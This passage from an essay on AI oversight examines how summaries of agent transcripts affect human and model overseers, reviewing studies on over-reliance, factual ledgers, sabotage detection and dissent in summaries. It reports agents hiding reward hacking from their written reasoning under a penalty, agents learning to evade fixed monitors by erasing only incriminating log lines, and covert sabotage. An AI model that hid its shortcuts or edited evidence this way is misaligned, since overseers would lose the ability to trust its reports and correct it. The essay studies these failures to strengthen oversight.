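*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing human overseers. It reports three small studies in which employees of a large technology company worked with an AI agent that uses a web browser. In the second study, twelve participants judged whether the agent's answers to research questions were correct. They saw each answer with one of three kinds of summary, and the agent's full record was always available on the same screen.

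Participants seldom used the full record. In about 36 judgments with each kind of summary, they turned to it eight times with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, four times with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and twice with a short text containing links to screenshots. They correctly judged only 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, compared with 65 percent with the checklist. The questions differed between the designs, so difficulty may explain part of that gap. But the participants' explanations point to a real problem. Many had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable ("the steps it followed from the plan seem logical"), even though a sensible plan is little evidence that the agent carried it out properly.

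In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links into the full record and tested this design on twelve new people. Accuracy was 77 percent, against 73 percent with the ordinary record, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 without it. With so few people, the true effect on confidence could be anything from negligible to very large. If it is real, the new design made people's mistakes harder to catch, because someone who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague.

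A larger study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), suggests that over-reliance comes from the verdict. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker and asked paid online workers to check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority vote of people working alone was right 71.3 percent of the time.

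They then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's work on these difficult sentences. When people saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. When people judged the difficult sentences with this kind of help and the fact-checker judged the rest, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the fact-checker alone.

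This direct evidence from AI oversight favors giving overseers evidence without conclusions, as a factual ledger does. But as the workers got better with practice, the quotations stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them do worse. A format that helps new reviewers may therefore hold back experienced ones.

### Overseers that reject too much

Overseers can also be too suspicious, and a single accuracy figure can't distinguish that from incompetence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as watching a radar screen, separates two quantities. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell flawed work from correct work. The decision threshold is how much doubt it takes before the overseer rejects something. Researchers calculate both from the share of flawed work rejected, *H*, and the share of correct work rejected, *F*:

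> sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
>
> threshold: *c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 98 percent becomes about 2. Suppose an overseer rejects 84 percent of flawed work and 16 percent of correct work. Then *d′* is 2 and *c* is 0. After a scandal, the overseer becomes nervous and rejects 98 percent of flawed work and 50 percent of correct work, so *d′* is still 2 but *c* is −1. If half of the work is flawed, accuracy has dropped from 84 to 74 percent, although the overseer can still tell flawed work from correct work equally well.

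In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to study language models as overseers. Five models made 4,551 judgments of restaurant recommendations across 19 tasks. Each task had several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and half of the recommendations violated one of them. The overseers also received customer reviews, including one that exposed the violation. The researchers varied the procedural trace, an account of the steps that the recommending assistant had supposedly taken. Every overseer judged each recommendation with no trace, with a short one and with each of two detailed ones. The most elaborate trace added a claim that the assistant had double-checked the requirement at issue, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong.

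Despite the false assurance, the overseers rejected at least 99 percent of the flawed recommendations, whatever the trace. But they also rejected 60 percent of the correct ones when given either of the detailed traces, up from 39 percent without a trace. They became more inclined to reject, while their ability to tell correct recommendations from flawed ones stayed about the same. The worst overseer, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58 percent of correct recommendations to 96 percent, and it was as confident when wrong as when right. Two Claude Opus models changed much less.

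Some of the wrong rejections occurred because, in one version of the task, the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described. The models cited this omission in about 60 percent of the wrong rejections. Adding the name removed that complaint and sharply reduced wrong rejections, but the three susceptible models still made more of them as the trace got longer. These models seemed to treat every claim they couldn't confirm as a failure.

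Chen and colleagues always showed the model the review that exposed the error, so they tested only whether an assurance can make a model ignore evidence in front of it. They didn't test what happens when the evidence is missing, which is the main danger with a summary. A model that receives only the words "benign error" can't weigh them against the tenth review.

Whether a suspicious overseer is a problem depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed trace prevented about 7 missed errors and caused about 105 extra false alarms. It is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error is at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. A missed case of an agent hiding its actions might well be that bad. But false alarms go to people who can read perhaps 50 transcripts a week, so each one takes the place of something that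 may need attention.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared the decisions of human overseers given only summaries of an AI system's behavior with those of overseers given the full transcripts of the same cases. More broadly, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on such oversight as mostly artificial checking tasks or theory.

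Findings about shoppers and search users apply only partly to trained reviewers. Reviewers also form first impressions, so a summary they read first will probably influence their judgment. But expertise may reduce the effect, as familiarity with the topic did for some of the search summaries, and so may having to defend a decision to a regulator. Real oversight summaries are also usually less slanted than the ones in these experiments.

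Other differences could make the problem worse. Reading four customer reviews takes a minute or two, while reading a transcript can take hours. An overseer also reads summaries every day, and most of them are accurate. Suppose one summary in 1,000 hides something serious and an overseer reads 200 a week. An overseer who checked every one would find a hidden problem about once every five weeks, and would probably start checking fewer of them well before finding the second. A ten-minute experiment with four products can't show that habit forming.

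An AI company could run the missing experiment with transcripts in which its staff have planted misbehavior. A third group of reviewers would get both the summaries and the transcripts, and all three groups would have equal time. The transcript readers would need decent software, because layout alone can affect accuracy. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that in a test with eight people, a better interface for reading agents' records raised correct answers from 80 to 93 percent. The company should log every time a reviewer in the third group opens a transcript, and calculate sensitivity and threshold separately. If summaries made reviewers less able to spot misbehavior, the company would need better summaries or more reading of originals. If summaries only made reviewers more reluctant to raise an alarm, new instructions about when to do so might be enough.

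## When do summaries weaken the evidence that oversight depends on, and when do they help?

Until a company runs that experiment, theory can narrow down the answer. A summary written only from the source record can't add information about what happened. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. Let θ stand for the fact an overseer wants to know, such as whether the agent deleted the log file to hide something. The record *X* depends on θ, and the summary *S* depends only on the record:

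> θ → *X* → *S*

Blackwell's theorem concerns an ideal decision maker, who draws every correct inference and has unlimited attention. For any decision, this person does at least as well on average with the record as with the summary, because they could use the record to write the same summary and then act as they would have after reading it. The converse also holds, though it is harder to prove. If one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, then someone could have produced the second by summarizing the first, perhaps with some random errors.

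Real overseers know less than an ideal one would, so they can learn things from a summary that they would miss in the transcript. For example, a summarizer may recognize that an obscure command erases a disk when the reader does not.

They also run out of time. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes people checking agents by hand as the only general strategy so far against agents that exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and considers it unlikely to scale. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for 200 transcripts, and four of them contain hidden misbehavior. A transcript takes an hour to read and a summary takes three minutes. Reading the whole transcript always reveals the misbehavior, while the summary reveals it 60 percent of the time. The reviewer can then expect to find

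- with ten transcripts: 4 × 10/200 = 0.2 cases a week
- with 200 summaries: 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 cases a week

Reading summaries would catch more misbehavior than reading transcripts even if the summaries revealed it only 6 percent of the time, because the reviewer could read just 5 percent of the transcripts. But if only ten transcripts arrive each week, the reviewer has time to read them all, and reading summaries instead could miss cases without catching any more.

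How much a summary loses also depends on what the overseer needs to know. "The agent deleted one log file" is enough to enforce a ban on deleting files, but enforcing a rule against deleting records of failed commands would also require knowing what the file contained. The company may not write that second rule until after the summary is made.

### Ledgers written before the rules

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested summaries whose writer did not know what they would be used to check. The method is meant for an organization that stores its agents' transcripts, writes a new rule after an incident and wants to know which agents had already broken it. One language model (the writer) reads each transcript once, without seeing the rules, and turns it into a ledger of what the agent did. Later, another model (the reader) receives only the ledger and one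 rule, and decides whether the agent broke the rule.

The researchers told the writer to record only facts, with no judgments or overall verdict, so that the reader couldn't copy a judgment made before the rule existed. The more successful of their two formats was a narrative ledger, a chronological prose account with a target length of about 1,100 tokens. It was supposed to cover every action, including details such as recipients, amounts and results.

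The 900 transcripts came from three existing tests of AI agents, 300 from each. In SHADE-Arena, agents handle tasks such as email and payments, and in half of these 300 transcripts the agent had also completed a hidden side task. In τ-bench, agents serve airline and retail customers. In τ²-bench, agents give technical support to phone company customers, who can also change settings themselves.

Nagarajan and colleagues then wrote eight sets of rules. Some rules forbid a single action, such as completing a purchase. Others forbid the same actions in plain words, without naming the software tools. The hardest rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone whose address the user hasn't mentioned, require the reader to combine several facts. A script worked out the correct answers from the logs, so they didn't depend on a model's opinion.

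The reader gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 10 for each rule. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen transcript that breaks the rule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half:

> AUC = P(violation scores higher) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

A reader that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

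The writer and the reader were both Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model. With narrative ledgers, the reader beat the same model reading full transcripts by a statistically significant margin on four of the eight sets of rules. On the other four, the researchers detected no difference, which doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

On the SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, the small model with ledgers also beat a 31-billion-weight version reading the full transcripts, with an AUC of 0.777 to 0.713. When false alarms were limited to about one in ten compliant transcripts, the small model caught 60 percent of the violations and the larger model caught 45 percent. But about four-fifths of the AUC lead comes from a single rule about email recipients. On the other three rules, the small model averaged 0.757 and the larger model 0.741. The larger model did better on two other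 sets, including one where it had to count orders and add up payments. A ledger can make up for a weaker model on some questions, but it isn't generally better than giving the transcript to a stronger model.

The clearest evidence that attention was the problem comes from another of the study's tests, in which the researchers gave the reader both the narrative ledger and the full action log, which contains every command and its result. An ideal reader can't do worse with extra information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. But this reader's AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.691 on the SHADE-Arena rules that combine facts, and from 0.920 to 0.789 on the plainly worded τ-bench rules.

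The small model also did better with full transcripts when it first had to list the actions relevant to the rule. There was then no significant difference between it and the ledger reader. Making such a list amounts to writing a short ledger for each rule, and on SHADE-Arena the model has to read about 30,000 tokens each time, compared with about 2,100 for a finished ledger. Including the tokens used to write the ledger, a single check uses slightly more tokens with a ledger (34,000) than without one (30,000). Eight separate checks use 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without.

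A ledger reader might have done well just by noticing that some agents looked generally suspicious. To rule this out, Nagarajan and colleagues made small edits that reversed the right answer, such as moving a spending limit from one cent above the largest purchase to one cent below it. The ledger reader got both versions right in 88 percent of pairs, compared with 60 percent for the same model reading transcripts, so it was evidently checking the rule.

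All the readers were fairly small models. A leading model may handle 30,000 tokens much better than Gemma did. People would need more than an hour to read that much dense text, so a good ledger might help them even more, but nobody in this study tested that.

### Where the ledgers failed

The ledger reader did much worse on 159 transcripts of agents operating a computer, with an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the same model reading the full transcripts. Most of the evidence was in file contents and command output, which the ledger writer had seen but left out. The ledger reader also did worse on two rules about what messages contained, such as a ban on passing on someone's private information. The entry "Sent an email to the supplier" is correct, but it doesn't show whether the email contained private information.

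In τ²-bench, the ledgers often recorded a change but not whether the agent or the customer had made it. The reader then attributed customers' actions to agents, which caused most of its false alarms on a rule about roaming.

Nagarajan and colleagues also checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The narrative ledgers gave that detail alongside the action only 71 percent of the time. When the same untrained model used their other format, which had seven fixed headings, the figure was 30 percent. Providing a heading for everything therefore doesn't guarantee that the summarizer will fill it in properly. In one example, the model reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out the amount, so nobody could use the summary to check a spending limit.

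The invented log-file case is an example of this gap. A ledger would very likely include the deletion, but it would include the failed command recorded in the file only if the writer copied enough of the file's contents, and these ledgers tended to leave contents out.

The sabotage results are a stronger reason for caution. The larger model reading full transcripts was best at detecting covert sabotage in all three settings tested. Readers with only ledgers beat the small model reading transcripts in just one setting, a synthetic calendar task. Safety teams worry more about covert sabotage than about unauthorized purchases. The study also didn't include agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger.

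These results don't justify a summary like "benign error", because the writers had instructions to leave verdicts out, and the ledgers from the untrained writer almost never contained any. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test ledgers with verdicts added, so their study can't show how much of the benefit came from leaving them out. In a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people relied too much on an AI's verdict but used its quotations well, which suggests that adding verdicts to the ledgers would have done harm.

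If a ledger omits a fact, every later check will miss it too. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organizations to keep the original transcripts and have a person read them before making any decision with serious consequences.

### Why safety evidence is easy to lose

A careless summary will probably keep a complaint that 200 users share, but it may lose evidence of a dangerous action, which often rests on a few unremarkable steps. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence in long agent transcripts as sparse, delayed and compositional. Only a few steps carry any sign of danger, the consequences may appear many steps after the cause, and steps that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination.

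Suppose an agent works through 400 steps. At step 30, it saves a password in its notes, and at step 350, it uses the password to open an account that nobody asked it to touch. Neither step stands out, because agents often take notes and log in to accounts. A summarizer that condenses the transcript in blocks of 50 steps could write eight accurate paragraphs about routine work without connecting the password to the login. A second summarizer working from those paragraphs could make the connection only if the paragraphs covering the two steps had both kept details that seemed unimportant at the time.

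Hong and colleagues built a detector for such cases. One model condenses the whole transcript into 16 slots filled with numbers rather than words, and another reads those slots together with the full transcript. They rejected judging from the condensed version alone because condensing inevitably loses detail. Their detector was the most accurate of the five methods they compared, on three safety tests and with each of four underlying models.

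Hong and colleagues also compared their method with MAGE, which keeps a running memory and updates it after each step. As the material in a fourth test got longer, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78 to 55 percent, while their method's fell from 79 to 76 percent. They argue that a running memory has to discard things before anyone can know what will matter, so weak early clues get overwritten. The same problem could affect a summarizer that updates its account of an agent every hour. However, the result may not carry over from a set of numbers to a paragraph of English, and the researchers were comparing a rival's method with their own.

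Combining a condensed version with the full record helped in TRACE but hurt the ledger reader on two sets of rules. Training may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. Hong and colleagues trained their system on transcripts labeled safe or unsafe, so it could learn how to use both sources for that one question. The ledger reader had no such training and faced a new rule each time.

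### Losses over several levels

A warning has to survive every step of the oversight pipeline to reach the person at the end. Suppose a company uses hierarchical summarization with two levels, and a manager's assistant then condenses the results into a weekly page. If each level keeps a given warning with probability 0.9, the chance that it reaches the page is

> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

More than a quarter of the warnings are lost over three levels, although each level passes on 90% of those it receives. If the warning depends on two separate details, like the password and the login, every level has to keep both. With the same odds for each detail, the chance of that falls to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

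This calculation assumes that every level has the same chance of keeping the warning, that the levels fail independently, and that nobody goes back to the transcript to restore lost warnings. Real losses could be smaller. Suppose 80 percent of warnings are so obvious that every level keeps them, and each level keeps the faint ones only half the time. The first level still keeps 90 percent overall, but about 83 percent of all warnings reach the page instead of 73 percent. But only one in eight of the faint warnings gets through, and the evidence that Hong and colleagues describe is mostly faint.

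Losses could also be larger, because higher-level summaries have less room for each warning. A warning that gets one sentence in the summary of a single transcript may compete with 500 others for space on the weekly page. If the three levels keep it with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, its chance of getting through all three is about 0.43.

### Three reviewers with one summary

Companies often ask several people to review the same case, on the reasonable theory that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three reviewers read the full record, and each misses a certain problem with probability 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

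> 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than one in a hundred. Now suppose all three read the same summary instead, and it omits the problem with probability 0.1. If the summary mentions the problem, each reviewer still misses it with probability 0.2. The chance that all three miss it becomes

> 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107

which is about 13 times as high. Hiring more reviewers hardly helps, because even a hundred of them would all miss the problem whenever the summary left it out.

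Giving each reviewer a separate summary would restore much of the protection. If the summaries' omissions were independent, each reviewer would miss the problem with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and all three would miss it with probability 0.022. Three summaries from the same model probably wouldn't protect as well, because their omissions wouldn't be independent.

These figures depend on assumptions that favor the full record. People with the same training and boss tend to make similar mistakes, so 0.008 is optimistic. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer finds the problem as easily in a long transcript as in a short summary. If tired reviewers skim the transcript and each misses the problem 60 percent of the time, all three miss it with probability 0.216, and the shared summary halves that risk. With the other numbers unchanged, the summary helps whenever a reviewer with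 the full record would miss the problem more than about 47 percent of the time.

### Monitors that talk to each other

Reviewers can also lose their independence by talking to each other, but this doesn't necessarily make them less accurate. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested this with three small models from different developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The models read 50 full transcripts of AI agents at work, including 25 in which the agent was secretly pursuing a malicious goal.

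Each model first rated the agent's behavior on its own, from 0 (safe) to 10 (harmful). The three models then discussed it in a simulated chat room, in messages averaging seven words, until they agreed on a rating or reached ten rounds. Afterward, each gave a private rating, which could differ from the group's. Six groups rated each transcript this way.

The groups' agreed ratings were closer to the truth than the average of the independent ratings in 19 of the 25 sabotage transcripts. The ratings of harmless transcripts show little sign that discussion simply made the models more alarmed, which would improve their scores on any sabotage transcript. The highest average rating for any harmless transcript was 2.7 before the discussion and 2.8 after it.

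Consensus improved accuracy here but left much less visible disagreement. Of the 447 private ratings that the researchers could compare with an agreed value, 417 matched it exactly. An overseer who sees three private ratings of 8 might take them for three separate opinions, though two of the models may have started at 5 and moved to 8. If the ten reviewers of the log file had met first and agreed on "error", even a perfect summary of their final views would have contained no dissent.

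The improvement may also depend on using different models. In two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and judging scientific papers, groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues didn't test copies or summaries in the safety task. Their monitors had all read the full transcript, so one could point out something that another had overlooked. If all three had read only the same summary, discussion could not have recovered what it left out.

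### When the account earns the reward

The calculations so far assume that omissions are accidental and happen at a fixed rate. That rate can change because of reactivity, which is when being measured changes behavior. Some law schools responded to their rankings by improving only the reported figures, and training can reward a language model for doing something similar. If the model loses points when its account of its work mentions a shortcut, it can score higher by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them.

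*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google estimated the effect of penalizing a model's written reasoning, the working notes it produces before it answers. Google analyzed an existing small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, had also affected the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the model's actual solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

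An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving, when it was apparently getting worse. If the 26 percent is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The run wasn't part of any model that Google released.

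This evidence concerns a model's reasoning about its own work, not a summary of another model's behavior. It applies most directly when an agent writes its own status report and training rewards reports that people like. It applies less directly to a separate summarizer, which has no shortcuts of its own to leave out. But developers also train summarizers on readers' ratings, and if busy readers rate tidy summaries that raise no problems higher, the summarizer may learn to write more of them.

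A company can create similar pressure without training anything. Suppose its staff try ten prompts for the summarizer and keep the one that leads to the fewest false alarms. They may have found the prompt that produces the most careful summaries, or the one that most often leaves out ambiguous signs of a problem. Either could produce the same count of false alarms, so the staff would have to look for problems in transcripts whose summaries raised no alarm to tell which one they had chosen.

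A summarizer that gets no reward for how its summaries look isn't under this pressure, but the agent it describes may be. Nagarajan and colleagues cite research in which agents trained against a fixed monitor learned to evade it. If an agent loses points whenever a summary mentions a deleted log file, it may stop interfering with the logs, or it may learn to leave the file in place and erase only the line about the failed command.

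## How can a summary keep judgment and dissent visible?

A summarizer can't restore a failed command that an agent kept out of the log. Developers have more control once the record exists, because they can decide what a summary must contain, who may correct it and how often somebody compares it with the source. Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards on people who oversee AI, so most of the evidence comes from intelligence analysis, scientific work and public consultation.

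### Facts, judgments and confidence

American intelligence agencies have had written rules for this since June 2007, less than five years after the public white paper on Iraq left out the words "we judge". The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015.

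Analysts must separate statements of information from statements of assumption or judgment. When a conclusion depends on an assumption, they have to say so and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they also name the evidence that would change their minds.

In a summary of an AI system's behavior, this separation guards against words like "benign", which present a judgment as if it were a fact. The tests of factual ledgers and the fact-checking experiment provide some evidence for it in AI oversight, but a summary without verdicts can still omit the fact that matters. Readers also have to do more work, because they must draw their own conclusions.

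ODNI fixes the meaning of words for likelihood as well. Analysts choose from one of two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
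| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It reflects how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well the analyst understands the subject. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two. An analyst might write of the deleted log file: "It is unlikely that the agent meant to hide anything. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has checked the backups."

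The analyst couldn't derive the judgment "unlikely" by counting reviewers. One reviewer in ten suspected concealment, but this doesn't make the probability 10 percent, because the other nine may not have noticed what the file contained.

The second sentence would probably be harder for a language model to write than the first. In the experiment on probability words, the models mostly chose phrases that express moderate certainty, whatever the evidence. It seems safer to have the summarizer list what people have and haven't checked, and let a person choose the confidence level.

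People find this hard too. An article from the CIA recounts a 1976 experiment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency printed percentages beside the judgments in two of its major product lines. A 2024 paper from National Intelligence University argued for refining or replacing confidence levels, even though they have explicit criteria. ICD 203 is an example of a developed practice. It requires agencies to evaluate their reports against its standards, but the directive itself contains no evidence that readers make better decisions as a result.

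### The log file again

The original summary was "reviewers judged the deletion a benign error". A version that follows these rules might read:

> Facts: During routine maintenance, the agent deleted a log file that recorded a command the agent had got wrong a minute earlier (transcript, steps 212 to 219).
>
> Judgments: Of ten reviewers, eight called the deletion an error, four of them with a hedge such as "probably". One was unsure. One suspected concealment because of the failed command (reviews 1 to 10).
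>
> Open question: Did the agent delete the file to hide the failed command? Nobody has checked the backups.
>
> Summary by model M, instructions version 12. Responsible: J. Ortiz, agent safety.

This version is just under 100 words long instead of seven. It includes both dissenting judgments, so dissent recall rises from 0 to 100 percent, and a reader can see what to do next.

This summary still contains choices. Mentioning the failed command so early makes the deletion look suspicious. If the agent deleted forty other log files in the same minute, a fair summary would have to mention that too. The reference to the transcript lets the reader check whether it did.

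### Links to the source

A link from each claim to the passage behind it makes unsupported claims easier to catch. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), people who work on drug development said they struggled to judge AI summaries without such links. Home Office caseworkers had the same trouble with summaries of asylum interviews. Software can now make these links quite precise. A tool described in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) splits a summary into single claims and finds candidate evidence for each among the sentences of the source documents.

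However, many readers don't open the links. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Click and hover rates for references stayed below 25 percent on every chatbot. The students still gave most of the chatbots average satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5.

Links may even do harm if readers don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even if the researchers had picked the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

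Citations can also be selective, since they lead only to passages that the summarizer used. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tried to fix this with an interface that also lists source-paper claims that an AI answer omits. They had 26 researchers edit AI-written text, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the AI significantly less when they saw unsupported and omitted claims, but they relied on its text about as much as before. The participants were short of time, and the extra information cluttered the screen.

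A company could therefore require people to open certain links. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in reviews of scientific literature, has such a rule for numbers. An AI may propose a sample size or an effect estimate, but a person has to confirm it in the source before it enters the results. An equivalent rule in AI oversight would require a person to open the source of any statement used to close a case.

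Another model could check the links, though it would be better at spotting false claims than omitted ones. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) thought AI might help them check citations they now overlook. They were reluctant to rely on it fully and proposed dividing the work by type of task.

### Counts beside the prose

A summary can list the reviewers' judgments in one line, such as "8 error, 1 unsure, 1 concealment", instead of writing "reviewers" when only a majority agreed. If the reviewers choose from fixed labels, an ordinary program can do the counting, so the language model can't miscount.

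A summary of ratings should give the spread as well as the average. In the test on jailbreak prompts, keeping the spread helped a reward model detect harmful answers, although that test concerned model training rather than human readers.

Fixed labels also have a drawback, because a worry that fits none of them ends up under "other". Counts of how many people hold each view may also strengthen the majority, as they did among readers of social media discussions. A count is therefore most useful next to the dissenter's reason, which readers can assess regardless of how many people share it.

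### A required section for dissent

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that models under-represent minority views by default. A heading that the summarizer must fill in reserves space for those views. ODNI's rules require analysts to tell readers about significant differences between agencies. Analysts must also consider alternative explanations, especially when an unlikely event could have serious consequences, as a concealed failure could.

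The heading can easily become a formality. If 950 of 1,000 summaries say "No significant dissent" under it, readers will soon skip the section in the other 50. ODNI's warning to analysts against boilerplate when they explain how their judgments have changed applies here too. One remedy is to include the heading only when somebody disagreed, and to require the summarizer to report how many people disagreed, why, and what evidence would settle the disagreement.

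A dissent section can also overstate how many people disagree. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of nine people who hold an opinion and one who holds the opposite. A summary that gives each side one statement of equal length includes everybody but is highly misleading about how common the two opinions are.

### What a guarantee of fair representation promises

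Voting theory offers an exact way to say how much representation a group deserves. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, combined it with language models. Their method turns the written opinions of *n* people into a slate of *k* statements and assigns each statement to an equal share of the people, *n*/*k*. It comes with a guarantee that they call balanced justified representation:

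> If at least *n*/*k* people would all rate the same possible statement at θ or higher, the slate must give at least one of them a statement that they rate at θ or higher.

Suppose 100 users comment on a chatbot and the slate has five statements, so *n*/*k* is 20. Twenty of the users would give at least 4 out of 5 to the statement "The chatbot praised work that it should have criticized." Under the guarantee, at least one of them gets a statement they rate 4 or higher. This is weak protection for a group of exactly twenty, and a group of nineteen gets none, but larger groups get more. If forty users share the complaint, at most nineteen can end up with a statement they rate below 4, because twenty such users would violate the guarantee.

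This guarantee would therefore not protect the tenth log-file reviewer's view in a short summary. With ten reviewers and two statements, a view needs five supporters to be guaranteed a place. Protecting a view held by one person would take ten statements, which is too many for a useful summary of ten reviewers' views.

The proof assumes that a language model can perfectly assess how well a statement represents a given person and identify which of all possible statements would best represent a given group. Real models can't, so Fish and colleagues also ran a trial. They condensed 100 Americans' opinions on abortion policy into five statements and assigned one to each of another 100 people. In this second group, 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below the middle of the scale.

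Boehmer and colleagues worked out how the guarantee changes when the model makes mistakes. If the model's statements get only 80 percent as many supporters as the best possible ones, and it makes no other errors, a group must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large for the guarantee to cover it. In the chatbot example, a complaint would need 25 supporters instead of 20.

They also divide the summary's length equally among the people it covers. If ten reviewers share 40 words, each controls four. That is enough for "one reviewer suspected concealment", but not for the reason that makes the suspicion worth checking. Proportional space suits a survey of what users like, but for evidence of danger, a company needs a separate rule that gives a serious warning as much space as it needs.

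Only asking a model for a proportional slate of statements worked less well than the full method Boehmer and colleagues developed. They gave GPT-4o people's drug reviews and suggestions for improving a city, and tested each slate against 100 alternative statements. When they only asked for proportionality, 13 to 65 percent of the alternatives revealed a group that the slate had neglected, compared with 5 to 19 percent under the full method. The ratings for this test came from another GPT-4o prompt, not from the people themselves. The full method took 31 to 65 minutes and roughly 10 to 25 million input tokens for each set of 41 to 80 people.

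The guarantee also leaves the model with a lot of hidden influence. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) objects that the method assumes the model finds the best statement, which gives the model control over which statements anyone considers.

Choosing from what people wrote avoids that problem. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several ways of picking a few opinions from Americans' comments about protests. On divisive questions, picking the most popular opinions represented people no better than picking at random. Rules based on proportional representation did much better when only two or three opinions could be shown.

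Hafid and colleagues point out that even these rules can leave out an opinion that is very new and very unpopular. They measure this risk with a coverage gap. The distance between two opinions is the share of people who voted differently on them, and the gap is the distance from the worst-covered opinion to the nearest selected one. An oversight team could use the same calculation to find the comment its summary covers worst, and have a person read it.

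### When an AI speaks for the dissenter

Dissent that is written down can still fail to influence anyone. The South Korean experiment with groups of three seniors and one junior tested two ways an AI system might help. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in detail.

The 24 groups chose an employee to promote or a contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors toward a safe choice and the junior toward a bold one, and the junior believed the seniors would decide his or her bonus. Every group discussed one task without AI. For the other task, half of the groups had an AI that raised its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In the remaining groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know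 about this feature.

The juniors' average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Rated the overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

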